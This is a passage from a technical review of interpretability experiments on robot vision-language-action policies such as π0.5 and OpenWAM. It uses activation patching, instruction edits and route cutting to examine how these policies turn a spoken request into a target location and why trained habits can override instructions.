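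As a control, the researchers patched π0.5 with random vectors of the same size as the recorded activity. The robot's actions then resembled neither task, and the override rate over 200 runs was 45.5%, close to chance. So the content of the recorded activity matters, not just the size of the disturbance. But because noise alone can produce an override rate near 50%, the rates for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 are hard to interpret. SmolVLA's average also combines different results for its two parts. Patching its action expert gave an override rate of 78.6% and tended to send the arm to the wrong place, while patching its vision-language part gave 25.6% and tended to make the robot stall.

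The 99.6% for π0.5 is also less informative than it looks. If the patch replaces the activity behind every correction that the action expert makes to its random starting numbers, the result is

final actions = donor's actions + (recipient's starting noise − donor's starting noise).

With matched starting noise, Grant and colleagues found that the patched network reproduced the donor's actions exactly, and the live camera images could no longer affect the movement. Such a patch works like playing back a recording, so the override rate should be near 100% whatever the network represents. In SmolVLA, the patch replaced only what one component adds at each layer. SmolVLA's lower override rate may therefore reflect a weaker patch as well as a different design.

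The same caution applies to the physical experiment. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a UR10e robot arm and patched it in the same way, this time with matched noise. When they replayed internal states from a block-stacking run while instructing the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, it went for the blocks in all 26 trials. In the opposite direction, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm never did the donor run's task in 49 trials without a patch, and did it once in 48 trials with a random patch.

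They then moved the donor's object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded coordinates, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. They conclude that the patched activity is a "coordinate-bound motor program". This seems right for activity so close to the output, but the result doesn't show that π0.5 normally stores its goals as coordinates. Without the patch, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

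Blending the recorded activity with the live activity restores some of the camera images' influence. The robot followed the donor in 4 of 35 runs when the recording had a weight of 25%, and in 34 of 35 when it had a weight of 50%. At 25%, the robot completed its own task in only 19 runs, down from 34 without a patch, so a weak patch can disrupt the robot's task without making it follow the donor.

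A much smaller patch had little effect. Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 numbers in the action expert's last layer that let a linear classifier tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. They copied only those 20 from one task to another in five pairs of tasks. The robot still did its own task every time in three pairs and two thirds of the time in a fourth. Copying all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero in four of the five pairs. They take this as evidence that the goal and the movement occupy separate parts of the activity. The result also shows that the numbers most useful to a classifier may not be enough to redirect the robot.

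### Restoring a missing instruction

In another experiment, Grant and colleagues kept the live images and edited only the activity at the instruction tokens. They first replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, such as a string of function words, so that the input no longer specified a task. They then edited one layer of the language pathway using activity recorded in the same scene under the true instruction.

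For π0.5 and SmolVLA, the edit in the table copies the average recorded activity at each instruction token. For the other policies, it adds the average difference in activity between the true instruction and the filler at each position. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
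| Filler only | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and edit | 137/150 | 44/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler and random edit | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler and another task's edit | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

The edit restored goal selection in four of the five architectures, fully or nearly so in three. In π0.5, adding a single direction at every instruction token in layer 2 produced 113 successes in 150 runs. Edits at layers 2 and 5 worked, but a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, so π0.5 seems to use the instruction in its early layers. The single-direction edit failed completely in SmolVLA, which needed a different edit at each position.

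These results are better evidence about goals than those from the replayed recordings, because the robot had to use its own camera to carry out the task. But nobody tested whether the edit could override a competing instruction. Most of the tests also used LIBERO-Goal, where the objects always start in the same places, so an edit that supplied the idea of the stove would lead to the same movement as one that supplied the stove's usual location.

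### Replacing everything the action expert reads

In π0.5, Chen and colleagues replaced the keys and values that the action expert reads from the vision-language part with keys and values computed from another task's first image and instruction. They repeated the swap every time the policy planned new actions. In GR00T N1.7, they replaced the corresponding output of the vision-language part.

The experiment used all 50 ordered pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the donor task's target was also in the recipient task's scene, with four runs per pair.

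| Result | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ended nearer the donor's object, with the swap | 109/200 | 121/200 |
| Ended nearer the donor's object, control | 0/200 | 0/200 |
| Completed the recipient's task, with the swap | 0/200 | 0/200 |
| Completed the recipient's task, control | 200/200 | 200/200 |
| Completed the donor's task, with the swap | 0/200 | 0/200 |

The swap clearly moved the arm, but the arm never completed a task. The action expert kept receiving the donor's first image, so its input never showed the arm approaching an object or the gripper closing.

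Because the swap included the donor's image, the arm may have gone to where the object stood in the donor's scene rather than where it stood in front of the robot. The results for individual pairs fit this idea. In π0.5, 25 pairs ended nearer the donor's object in all four runs, and 21 did so in none. If LIBERO-Object's targets were split evenly between its two training places, the two tasks would share a target place in about 22 of the 50 pairs. In those pairs, an arm going to the donor's place would reach the recipient's own target. In GR00T N1.7, 19 pairs never ended nearer the donor's object, and 14 of them were among the 21 in π0.5. This explanation is a guess, and the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

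Chen and colleagues also patched single decisions in LIBERO-Goal, taking the new keys and values from the same image with a different instruction so that only the instruction changed. The resulting change in the planned actions had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the demonstrated movement for the task in the new instruction, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. The instruction's contribution therefore steers the action in roughly the right direction.

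These patches covered only the last layer and had a small effect. Restoring the original task's state in that layer moved the planned actions 0.018 closer to that task's demonstration on the researchers' distance measure. Restoring it in every layer moved them 0.55 closer, although the first action got slightly worse. The action expert evidently doesn't get most of its information from the last layer.

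On recordings from a real UR5e arm, swapping only the instruction's contribution redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, and swapping only the image's contribution did so in about one fifth. The plans were computed from recorded frames, so the arm never carried them out.

### Separating the object from its location

The clearest test of what a patch transfers comes from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which covers π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, a related open VLA. It treats the choice of target as a small calculation with three variables:

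- the layout V, which gives the location of each object
- the identity S of the requested object
- the location G of that object, so that G = V(S).

In the recipient run, an apple is on the left and a banana is on the right. The instruction asks for the apple, so the arm goes left. For comparison A, the researchers use a donor run in which the fruits have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana. The donor's arm also goes left, because its banana is on the left.

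Now they copy some of the donor's activity into the recipient. If this activity carries the identity "banana", the recipient combines it with its own layout, where the banana is on the right, so the arm goes right. If it carries the location "left", the arm keeps going left.

In comparison A, a patch that carries the layout also sends the arm right, because the recipient is still looking for the apple and the donor's layout has the apple on the right. Comparison A alone therefore can't distinguish identity from layout, so the researchers add two more comparisons. The donor and recipient differ only in the request in B and only in the layout in C.

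| Comparison | Donor's layout | Donor's request | Arm if the patch carries layout | Arm if it carries identity | Arm if it carries location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swapped | Banana | Right | Right | Left |
| B | Same | Banana | Left | Right | Right |
| C | Swapped | Apple | Right | Left | Right |

Each kind of information leaves the arm going left in exactly one comparison, so the three results together identify what the patch carries.

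### Measuring how far the arm moves

Patches often move the arm only part of the way. The researchers therefore use a transfer score,

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²,

where τ_o is the recipient's normal path, τ_patch is its path with the patch, and τ_ref is its path when the instruction asks for the other object in the same scene. The angle brackets denote a dot product. E is 0 if the patch does not move the path towards the other object and 1 if it moves the path all the way.

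For a simplified example that compares only where the paths end, suppose the apple is 10 cm left of centre and the banana is 10 cm right of it. In (sideways, forwards) coordinates, the reference path ends (20, 0) cm from the normal one, and a patch moves the end of the path by (15, 4) cm. The dot product is 15 × 20 + 4 × 0 = 300, and the squared length of the reference shift is 400, so E = 0.75. The 4 cm of forward movement doesn't affect E because the reference shift is entirely sideways. To check whether E had missed important movements of this kind, the researchers also measured total displacement, which peaked at the same layers.

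The experiment used 26 scenes built from 13 pairs of household objects. Each comparison had 52 ordered donor-recipient pairs, each patched with eight different sets of starting noise, for 416 patches per site and comparison. The experiment included more than 775,000 patches in total.

### Where identity becomes location

The researchers first patched the connections through which the action expert reads from the vision-language part, either one at a time or three neighbouring ones together. They averaged the scores for comparisons B and C.

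| Policy | Highest E, one connection | Highest E, three connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Over 0.50 | Nearly 0.70 |
| π0.5 | Over 0.35 | Over 0.70 |
| MolmoAct2 | Nearly 0.30 | Over 0.40 |

In each policy, the effect was concentrated in a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. In comparison A, E stayed within ±0.022 at every connection, as expected if the action expert receives a location.

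These patches replaced the activity at every token, so they could have delivered the donor's layout and the requested identity separately. The action expert could then have worked out the location itself and still gone left in comparison A. To rule this out, the researchers patched only the image tokens, only the noun or only the text, at the same layers. A patch that carried just the layout or just the identity would have sent the arm right. In comparison A, E stayed within 0.05 of zero, while the same layers gave scores of 0.42 to 0.88 in B and C. The vision-language part had therefore worked out the location by these layers.

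Patches at earlier layers show how it gets there.

| Where the patch goes | Comparisons in which the arm moves | What the patch carries |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, early layers | A and C | Layout |
| The noun, such as "apple", early layers | A and B | Identity |
| Other text tokens, later layers | B and C | Location |
| Image tokens in π0.5, middle layers | B and C, with A declining | Increasingly location |

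In the early layers, patching the tokens from the more influential camera gave scores close to 1. That camera was the wrist camera in π0.5 and MolmoBot and the exterior camera in MolmoAct2. Patching the noun had less effect in deeper layers, as the location appeared at other text tokens.

Comparison C gives the most direct evidence for this shift. The donor and recipient have the same instruction, yet copying the donor's activity at the instruction tokens in a later layer sends the arm to the other side. By that layer, activity at these tokens includes information about where the object is. A probe there could therefore detect the request in an early layer and the perceived location in a later one.

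The states that change the target can be at tokens other than the object's name. In MolmoAct2, patching four text tokens at layer 18 produced 89% of the effect of patching all the text: the object's name, the full stop after the command, the next word "The", and a "the" in a later phrase about the robot's state. A few layers later, more of the effect came from a special token just before the action output.

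π0.5 differs from the other two policies because its image tokens can take in information from the instruction. In comparison B, the donor and recipient have identical images, yet patching π0.5's image tokens in the middle layers redirects the arm. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image comes before the instruction and cannot draw on it, so the same patch does nothing. An "image" token in π0.5 may therefore already reflect the goal.

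The researchers also checked the narrow band by training MolmoBot with only 3 of the 36 connections. Average success over 3,000 simulated runs was 46.7%, versus 46.9% for the original. When they instead started from the released network, kept only one layer's connection and trained further, success was 44.5% with layer 24, which is inside the band, and 17.8% with layer 12, which is outside it. Because the patches covered only the first moment of each run, these results are useful evidence that the band also matters later in a task.

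But the band is not the only route, because the arm still moved appreciably towards the other object when the researchers patched every connection except the strongest three. The experiment also used only two locations, and a target "location" could be a coordinate or a plan for a particular reach. The results don't cover policies that ignore their instructions, because E requires a policy whose path changes when someone asks for the other object.

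### How a request and an image combine

Experiments on vision-language models that do not control a robot show in more detail how a network could compute G = V(S). In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?". They designed each donor and recipient pair so that copying the request, the layout, the chosen panel or the final answer would each lead to a different letter.

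The model finds the panel through attention, which matches one token's query against the keys of other tokens. At the word "star", the query depends on the requested shape, and the keys of the image tokens depend on which shape is in which panel. Gandikota and colleagues patched a few of the components that do this matching.

| Patch | Information transferred | Share of predicted answers |
|---|---|---|
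| Queries | The donor's request | 81.0% |
| Image keys | The donor's layout | 83.1% |
| Both | The donor's chosen panel | 95.0% |

The effect of a patch also changed with depth. A patch at the colon just before the answer had almost no effect up to layer 20. From layers 23 to 29, it transferred the choice of panel, and the model read the letter in that panel from its own image. From layer 30 onwards, it copied the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. Late patches in π0.5's action expert similarly copy the finished movement.

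*Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) reports a similar progression in models answering questions about relative position. When two objects swap places, the most effective place to patch moves from the tokens that describe the scene to the mention of the queried object, and then to the final token. With an image, patching all the visual tokens restored nearly all the correct answers, but patching only those in the object's region restored fewer. A patch limited to the object may therefore miss some of the information about its position.

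An instruction can also change how the network represents the image. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) placed the question before the image so that it could influence the image tokens. They trained probes on each object's tokens to predict whether the question referred to that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. When they replaced the question with a plain description of the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer, so merely mentioning an object did not produce the signal.

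To test whether the models used this signal, the researchers measured the average difference between a model's activity for an object when the question referred to it and when it did not. They then added this difference to one object's activity and subtracted it from another's. After this edit, a model asked to name the shape to the left of a green circle would name the shape on the right. The edits succeeded about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes/no and spatial questions. They worked better than random vectors of the same size. A difference learned from one type of question usually worked for others, and even on photographs, so it seems to be a general marker of the relevant object.

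The tokens of the relevant object also represented its colour and shape more strongly in later layers. When Song and colleagues froze those tokens partway through the network, the model became less confident in the right answer.

This could be happening at the image tokens of π0.5, where a patch can redirect the arm even though the images are identical. But nobody has yet taken a robot policy and added such a mark to one object while subtracting it from another. That experiment would change the target without bringing in a donor's image or coordinates.

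### A faster method and its errors

Activation patching requires a separate run for every site, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. *Attribution patching* estimates the effect at every site from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation used in training to find how each internal number affects the output.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two methods in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO's long tasks, for example by swapping "left" and "right", replacing an object's name or removing the text. They then restored the original activity at one layer of the action expert. If M is the policy's error in reproducing the demonstrated actions, the true effect of restoring layer ℓ is

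M(with a_clean at layer ℓ) − M(altered run),

and the estimate is

(a_clean − a_altered) · ∇M,

where a is the layer's activity and ∇M is the rate at which the error changes with each number in it, measured in the altered run.

Attribution patching assumes that the error changes at a constant rate between the altered activity and the original. Suppose a later unit outputs 0 until its input reaches 1, after which its output rises by the same amount as its input. If the altered input is 0 and the original is 3, restoring the original raises the output by 2. But the output's rate of change at an input of 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

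Attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the effects measured by activation patching for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for π0.5. Some of the worst errors came from reversed directions. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching estimated almost no effect where activation patching found a large one. A map of π0.5 based on attribution patching alone could therefore point to the wrong layers.

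With both methods, changes in the instruction affected the action mostly through early layers, although π0.5 also had some influential later ones. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had a fairly small effect. However, Wulff and Cangelosi always measured the error against the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement, so their results show where language influences the action but not whether it sends the arm to the right object.

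## Is a goal that is encoded but not obeyed unused or outweighed?

There are two explanations for why a robot fetches the wrong object even though a probe can decode the right one. Jiang and colleagues describe a gap between representation and control, in which the network encodes the requested object but little of that information reaches the action. Ji and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues argue that the request does influence the action but is outweighed by a learned preference. The second explanation has good support for π0.5 when a familiar object has moved. For most other policies, nobody has run the experiment that would decide between them.

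### What each reading predicts

Suppose a request pulls a robot's arm towards a plate with strength i, and habit pulls it towards a mug with strength p. The robot fetches the mug whenever i is smaller than p. The request is unused if i is 0, and outweighed if i is above 0 but below p. The robot fetches the mug in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by watching it.

Jiang and colleagues support their reading by noting that only a small share of the action expert's input comes from the instruction tokens, and that the activity at those tokens shifts from target to scene. They don't claim that i is exactly 0, since a new instruction changes the network's action predictions, though not necessarily towards the requested object.

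Removing the goal signal should change nothing if it is unused, but should make the arm lean further towards the mug if it is outweighed. Weakening the habit should be enough to make the robot obey if the signal is outweighed, but not if it is unused. When Fang and colleagues took the usual object off the table, success on new requests doubled. This fits the view that the signal is outweighed, although removing the object also made the scene simpler.

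### Separating the request from the preference

Ji and colleagues propose that a policy attaches two marks to the objects it sees. An instruction mark I goes on the requested object, and a prior mark P goes on the object the policy learned to favour in training. Let B be the favoured object, A another object in the same scene, and v_A and v_B the activity due to their appearance. The network's activity at each object is then as follows.

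| Instruction | Activity at A | Activity at B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| Asks for B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Subtracting B's activity from A's under each instruction gives

Δ_A = (v_A − v_B) − P + I and Δ_B = (v_A − v_B) − P − I.

The part that the two differences share is U = (v_A − v_B) − P. So Δ_A = U + I and Δ_B = U − I, and therefore

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and U = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

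The image is the same under both instructions, so the objects' appearance cancels out of I. B is also the favourite under both instructions, so the preference P has the same sign in both differences, just as the appearances do. Changing the instruction therefore can't separate "this is the favourite" from "this is the red one". A researcher would have to change which object is the favourite while keeping the image the same, perhaps by training two copies of the policy on different pairings.

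The arithmetic is exact for any two pairs of measurements, but calling the results "marks" assumes that the network marks A and B in the same way. If it marks A with I_A and B with a different vector I_B, the formula for I returns their average, and half of their difference ends up in U.

In layer 8 of OpenWAM, the average I had a length of 3.4 to 4.0 and the average U had a length of 21 to 26, depending on the set of scenes. The instruction mark is thus small but consistent. Its average direction in 96 scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with its average direction in 36 others.

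The researchers also estimated a direction r along which the action depends on the difference between the two objects. On the 96 scenes, U had a component of −10.4 along r and I had a component of 3.9, where positive numbers favour A. When the request is for A, the sum is −10.4 + 3.9 = −6.5, and when it is for B, the sum is −10.4 − 3.9 = −14.3. Both are negative, so the robot goes to B either way. This result would be expected if the goal were outweighed, but it rests on a linear estimate of how the network uses the difference.

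### What amplification shows

The interventions used 132 scenes from LIBERO-CF, each with two candidate objects. They edited OpenWAM's layer-8 activity each time it planned new actions, without retraining it. One edit added 32 copies of I to the requested object. The other, meant to move the preference, subtracted 64 units along the average direction of U from the requested object and added them to the favourite.

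| Edit | Completed the new request | Completed the usual task when asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 (3.8%) | 132 |
| Instruction mark amplified | 70 (53.0%) | 132 |
| Preference redirected | 67 (50.8%) | 131 |

The share of runs in which the gripper reached the requested object rose from 7% to 80% with the first edit and to 84% with the second. OpenWAM clearly has the skills for these tasks, and activity in layer 8 can select between them. Ji and colleagues conclude that the instruction mark was present before the edits but too weak to determine which object the gripper reached.

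However, a signal that steers the robot when amplified may have contributed nothing at its natural strength. Suppose the arm goes to A when a score is positive, the preference contributes −10, and I is 1. In one network, I is added to the score. In another, a later unit passes on only the part of I above 5, so it contributes nothing at 1.

| Network | Natural strength | I removed | 32 copies of I added |
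|---|---|---|---|
| Adds I to the score | −9 | −10 | 23 |
| Passes on only the part above 5 | −10 | −10 | 18 |

Amplifying I sends the arm to A in both networks, although the second did not use I beforehand. Only removing I distinguishes them, and only if the researcher measures how far the arm leans, because the arm goes to B either way. For OpenWAM, the researchers used such a measure, scoring how much the first 32 commands move the gripper towards one object rather than the other. This score predicts very well which object the robot will grasp first, but their appendices report no run in which they removed I from the original policy.

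The size of the edit makes this a real concern. In a typical scene, 32 copies of I form a vector nearly three times as long as U, which is the entire instruction-independent difference between the objects. If the signals added up as the estimate along r suggests, two or three extra copies should be enough to change the outcome in the average scene. Success rates with two or three copies would test the explanation much better, but the paper reports only the result for 32.

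OpenWAM also does not report a control with a random direction. The researchers edited only the patches that show the requested object, which they located with the simulator's outlines, so any strong edit to those patches might draw the arm there. Grant and colleagues, and Song and colleagues, compared their edits with random vectors of the same size, and OpenWAM needs the same comparison.

The two edits are also not fully independent. The average directions of U and I have a cosine of −0.21 to −0.30, so subtracting U also adds some I. At a strength of 64, the requested object gains 13 to 19 units along I, four to five times the mark's natural size. Redirecting the preference may therefore work partly by amplifying the request.

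### Unused on one route, used on another

Ji and colleagues did exchange signals at their natural strength in a different world-action model, Motus. Its tokens form three streams that share information through attention: one for video, one for action, and one for a vision-language model's understanding of the scene. The instruction reaches the video stream through a text encoder and the understanding stream through the vision-language model.

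The researchers tested 87 sets of instructions that differed in one word while the image stayed the same. Motus changed its behaviour detectably in only six sets, all of which concerned relative position or which arm to use. In four of these, the researchers replaced the instruction on one route and left it unchanged on the other. They measured the shift in the planned movement with the same kind of transfer score as in the patching experiments, where 0 means no shift and 1 means a complete shift.

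The instruction controlled the movement through the video stream. Replacing the text that feeds that stream gave scores of 0.998 to 1.003, compared with −0.003 to 0.053 for replacing the input to the vision-language model. Yet changing one word altered the understanding stream's activity at image positions by 9% to 17%, and 61% of the action stream's attention went to the understanding stream. A researcher who examined only the understanding stream would find that it carried information about the instruction and received plenty of attention, but had almost no effect on the movement.

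The same network can therefore use a goal in one place and leave it unused in another. The experiment doesn't show that a request can be outweighed, because it covers only cases in which Motus already responded to the instruction. In the other 81 sets, the request may have had a weak influence or none.

### Cutting the two routes in π0.5

π0.5 also has two routes from the instruction to the movement. The image tokens can read the instruction, and the action expert then reads the image tokens. The action expert can also read the instruction tokens directly. Zhang and colleagues cut each route by preventing the tokens involved from attending to the instruction, in every layer and at every step of action generation. The images and the instruction stayed the same.

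The experiment used five LIBERO-Object scenes, each run 40 times, in which the requested object had swapped places with another. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

| Route cut | Moved object | Its training place | Other training place | Elsewhere | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 14 | 38 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 33 | 55 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 41 | 34 | 81 |
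| Both | 4 | 86 | 74 | 36 | 8 |

The first column uses the stricter count, so only 120 of the 200 runs are eligible, and reaches to objects that had landed on the other training place are in the third column instead. With those reaches included, the counts are 43 with no cut, 6 with the image route cut, 104 with the direct route cut and 11 with both cut.

This is stronger evidence than amplification because the researchers removed a signal that the network itself had computed, at its normal strength. Without the image route, the reaches to the moved object disappeared, so that route must have been contributing to them. Removing the direct route more than doubled these reaches, so it had been suppressing them. The extra reaches also depended on the image route, since only four reaches remained when both routes were cut.

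In a larger repeat with 250 runs per condition, cutting the image route reduced reaches to moved objects from 35 to 0, while cutting the direct route increased them from 35 to 71. General damage to the network could explain the fall but hardly the rise. It also explains the fall poorly, because π0.5 still reached objects in their usual places in 213 of 250 runs without the image route. That cut did some harm, but the robot could still reach and grasp.

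Preventing the image tokens from attending to just the requested object's name was enough to reduce the number of reaches to 0. Hiding just the name from the action expert had no such effect, with 30 reaches compared with 29. The other instruction tokens may have already carried the information, since instruction tokens also attend to one another.

To test what the direct route carries, the researchers used the scene where the orange juice had moved, giving the image tokens the correct instruction and the action expert an instruction for a second object. The gripper closed where that second object had been during training in 16 of 50 runs, compared with none when the action expert received the correct instruction or nothing. When the image tokens received no instruction, the gripper went there in all 50 runs. The direct route can thus supply a location learned in training for whichever object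 the instruction names.

The scene alone must also account for much of the old habit. With both routes cut, no instruction reaches the action expert, yet the gripper still closed at one of the two training places in 160 of 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cuts don't completely separate the two influences, because the image tokens may also carry a remembered place and the instruction tokens contain information from the image.

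### Why familiar scenes hide the conflict

When every object was in its usual place, π0.5 reached the requested object in all 200 runs, and in 199 of 200 with the direct route cut. Finding the object and going to its memorized location lead to the same spot, so either is enough. A researcher who tested the direct route only in familiar scenes would conclude that it hardly matters.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) made similar cuts in the original LIBERO scenes. They blocked the exchange between image and text tokens, the action expert's access to the text, or its access to the images. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 200 runs per suite.

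| Blocked | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Image–text exchange | 77.0% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| Action expert's access to text | 99.0% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 39.0% |
| Both of the above | 70.5% | 46.0% | 10.5% | 71.5% |
| Action expert's access to images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite because only the instruction identifies the task. π0.5 performed as well as usual when the action expert had no direct access to the text. When the images and text couldn't exchange information, its success rate fell to 11.5%, about what it would score by always doing the same task. In familiar scenes, then, the instruction determines the task almost entirely through the image tokens.

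This weakens the argument Jiang and colleagues base on the instruction tokens' small share, because their measure counts whatever the instruction contributes through the image tokens as part of the image's share.

The results for the long tasks show that blocking only one connection can be misleading. Blocking the image–text exchange reduced success to zero, but blocking the action expert's access to the text as well raised it to 71.5%. The robot usually completes these tasks without the exchange, so the exchange can't be strictly necessary for them. Text that hasn't been combined with the image seems to be worse for the action expert than no text.

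The instruction's content also explains little of the fall to 39% on the long tasks. Blocking only the instruction words lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the four suites, while blocking all the text, including a start token and a newline token, lowered it by nearly 14. Shi and colleagues accordingly say their results show what is necessary "under this defined intervention".

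Their results for OpenVLA are harder to interpret. Blocking either the image–text exchange or access to the text during action generation reduced its success to zero in every suite, even those where the scene is enough to identify the task. The cuts therefore seem more likely to have stopped the network from working than to have removed only its goal. All the scenes were familiar, so none of these cuts shows what happens when the instruction conflicts with habit.

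### Why π0 differs

π0 has the same two routes, but neither cut made it reach the moved object by the stricter count. With no cut, the gripper closed at the object's training place in 197 of 200 runs, and with the direct route cut it did so in 198. No suppressed attempt to find the object emerged.

The likely reason is that π0 no longer connects the name to the object in view. Zhang and colleagues moved nine objects and measured the attention from each object's name to the image patches showing it. In π0.5, this attention was 6.4 times the image average, falling to 1.3 when the instruction named something else. In π0, it was 0.8 times the average when the instruction named the object. Replacing the name in the instruction also changed π0.5's image tokens most at the objects involved, but changed π0's more elsewhere in the image.

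Both policies started from the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, in which naming an object draws attention to it. The difference was already present in the versions trained on robot data but not yet on LIBERO. So π0 seems to have lost this effect during its general robot training, while π0.5 kept it.

The request strongly affects π0's behavior, since naming a different object sends the arm to a different training location. But π0 lacks a usable signal for where the object is now, so its habit of going to training locations has no competing signal to outweigh. So neither "unused" nor "outweighed" quite describes π0's case.

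Cutting π0's image route also shows why the stricter count matters. The gripper moved to the other training place in 72 runs, and in 31 of those it happened to close on the requested object, which was there. The robot completed 22 tasks, compared with none before the cut, but there was no sign that it had located the object.

### Guidance by separate routes

Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a method for correcting π0.5, which they call pathway-separated guidance. At each of its ten steps, the action expert computes a correction v. The method also computes what v would be if the main camera's image tokens couldn't read the object names, and what it would be if the action expert couldn't read the instruction. Subtracting each of these from v gives the contribution of the image route, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. The robot then uses

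ṽ = v + 5v_g − v_d.

Suppose the moved object is on the right (positive) and its training place is on the left (negative). If the image route contributes +1 and the direct route −3, then v = −2 and the arm goes left. The corrected value is −2 + 5 + 3 = 6, which sends the arm right. The guidance that Fang and colleagues used multiplies the effect of the whole instruction by 1.5, which gives 1.5 × (−2) = −3 and sends the arm further left. This is presumably why their method made the robot miss the moved soup more often.

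| Test | Reached target, before | Reached target, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, positions swapped | 22.0% | 52.6% | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Three suites, positions swapped | 62.6% | 76.5% | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Three suites, new request | 44.6% | 50.4% | 29.6% | 34.3% |
| LIBERO-Goal, moved over 30 cm | 24% | 50% | 6% | 13% |
| Ordinary LIBERO tasks | – | – | 96.7% | 95.2% |

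The method needs no retraining. Unlike the edits to OpenWAM, it doesn't give the network the target's location, so whatever draws the arm to the object must come from π0.5's own processing. It adds about 50% to the computing time for each batch of actions.

Both parts of the correction help. In 200 runs with swapped positions, the original policy reached the target 42 times. Removing the direct contribution raised this to 75, amplifying the image contribution raised it to 89, and doing both raised it to 105. The researchers chose the strengths of these two changes using some of the tasks and starting positions in the evaluation. But on LIBERO-Object runs with different tasks and starting positions, the share of runs that reached the target still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

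Like the amplified mark in OpenWAM, a gain from multiplying v_g by five doesn't show what v_g does at its natural strength. But here the researchers also subtracted v_g. On three tasks, reaches fell from 18 of 60 to 2. On the other seven, they barely changed, from 24 of 140 to 21, so the image route evidently doesn't help with every object.

The same guidance barely helped π0, which reached the moved object in 6 of 500 runs, up from none, and completed no task. One would expect this result if π0 has no signal for the object's location that the guidance could amplify.

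### Which reading fits which policy

The answer for π0.5 depends on the object. The guidance increased reaches to the moved milk from 0 to 46 of 50, so the network had encoded a good deal about where the milk was even though the robot usually failed to reach for it. For the barbecue sauce, guidance added no reaches after the swap, and in all ten frames that the researchers checked, its name drew no more attention to it than some other object's name did. "Outweighed" is a fair description for the milk, but the network may never have connected the barbecue sauce's name to the object.

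This may help explain a disagreement between the studies. Jiang and colleagues found attention fixed on the old target in an example where the request was for barbecue sauce, which π0.5 has trouble locating by name. In five scenes with new requests, Zhang and colleagues found that the requested object's name drew 4.5 times the average attention to the right object, although π0.5 almost never reached it.

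The case for "outweighed" is still weaker for new requests than for moved objects, because the researchers cut the routes only in tests where they had moved objects. With guidance, π0.5 reached the target in 23% of new requests in LIBERO-Object, up from 13%. Habit therefore seems to have outweighed the request in some of the failures, but most remain unexplained.

OpenWAM's results are compatible with the instruction being outweighed rather than unused, and its instruction mark is consistent enough to make that plausible. Until someone removes the mark, or shows that modestly strengthening it is enough to make the agent obey, the results establish only that the network can respond to such a mark.

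The results that Jiang and colleagues report for GR00T N1.7, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA are consistent with the goal being either unused or outweighed, so the question remains open for these models. A small contribution from the instruction tokens is evidence that the goal is unused only if the instruction cannot affect the action by another route, and in π0.5 the other route turned out to be the important one.

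## What changes inside a policy when training separates the scene from the task?

If the ambiguity comes from demonstrations in which commands and scenes always go together, training on data that varies them separately should change both what a robot does and what a probe detects. Researchers can test this by comparing a policy trained on such data with a copy trained on the usual demonstrations. Three studies from 2026 did this in different ways, and in all three, the robots became much better at following new requests or finding moved objects. The evidence about what changed internally is fairly good for OpenWAM and thin for the other policies.

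### Why imitation learning can't tell the two policies apart

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 learn by *flow matching*. In training, the action expert receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement a and random numbers a₀,

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta,

where t lies between 0 and 1. It learns to output the direction from the random numbers to the movement, and the loss is the average of

‖v(aₜ, t, s, ℓ) − (a − a₀)‖²,

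where v is the network's output, s the scene and ℓ the instruction. As Chen and colleagues point out, the output with the lowest loss is the average direction given everything the network receives:

v* = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ].

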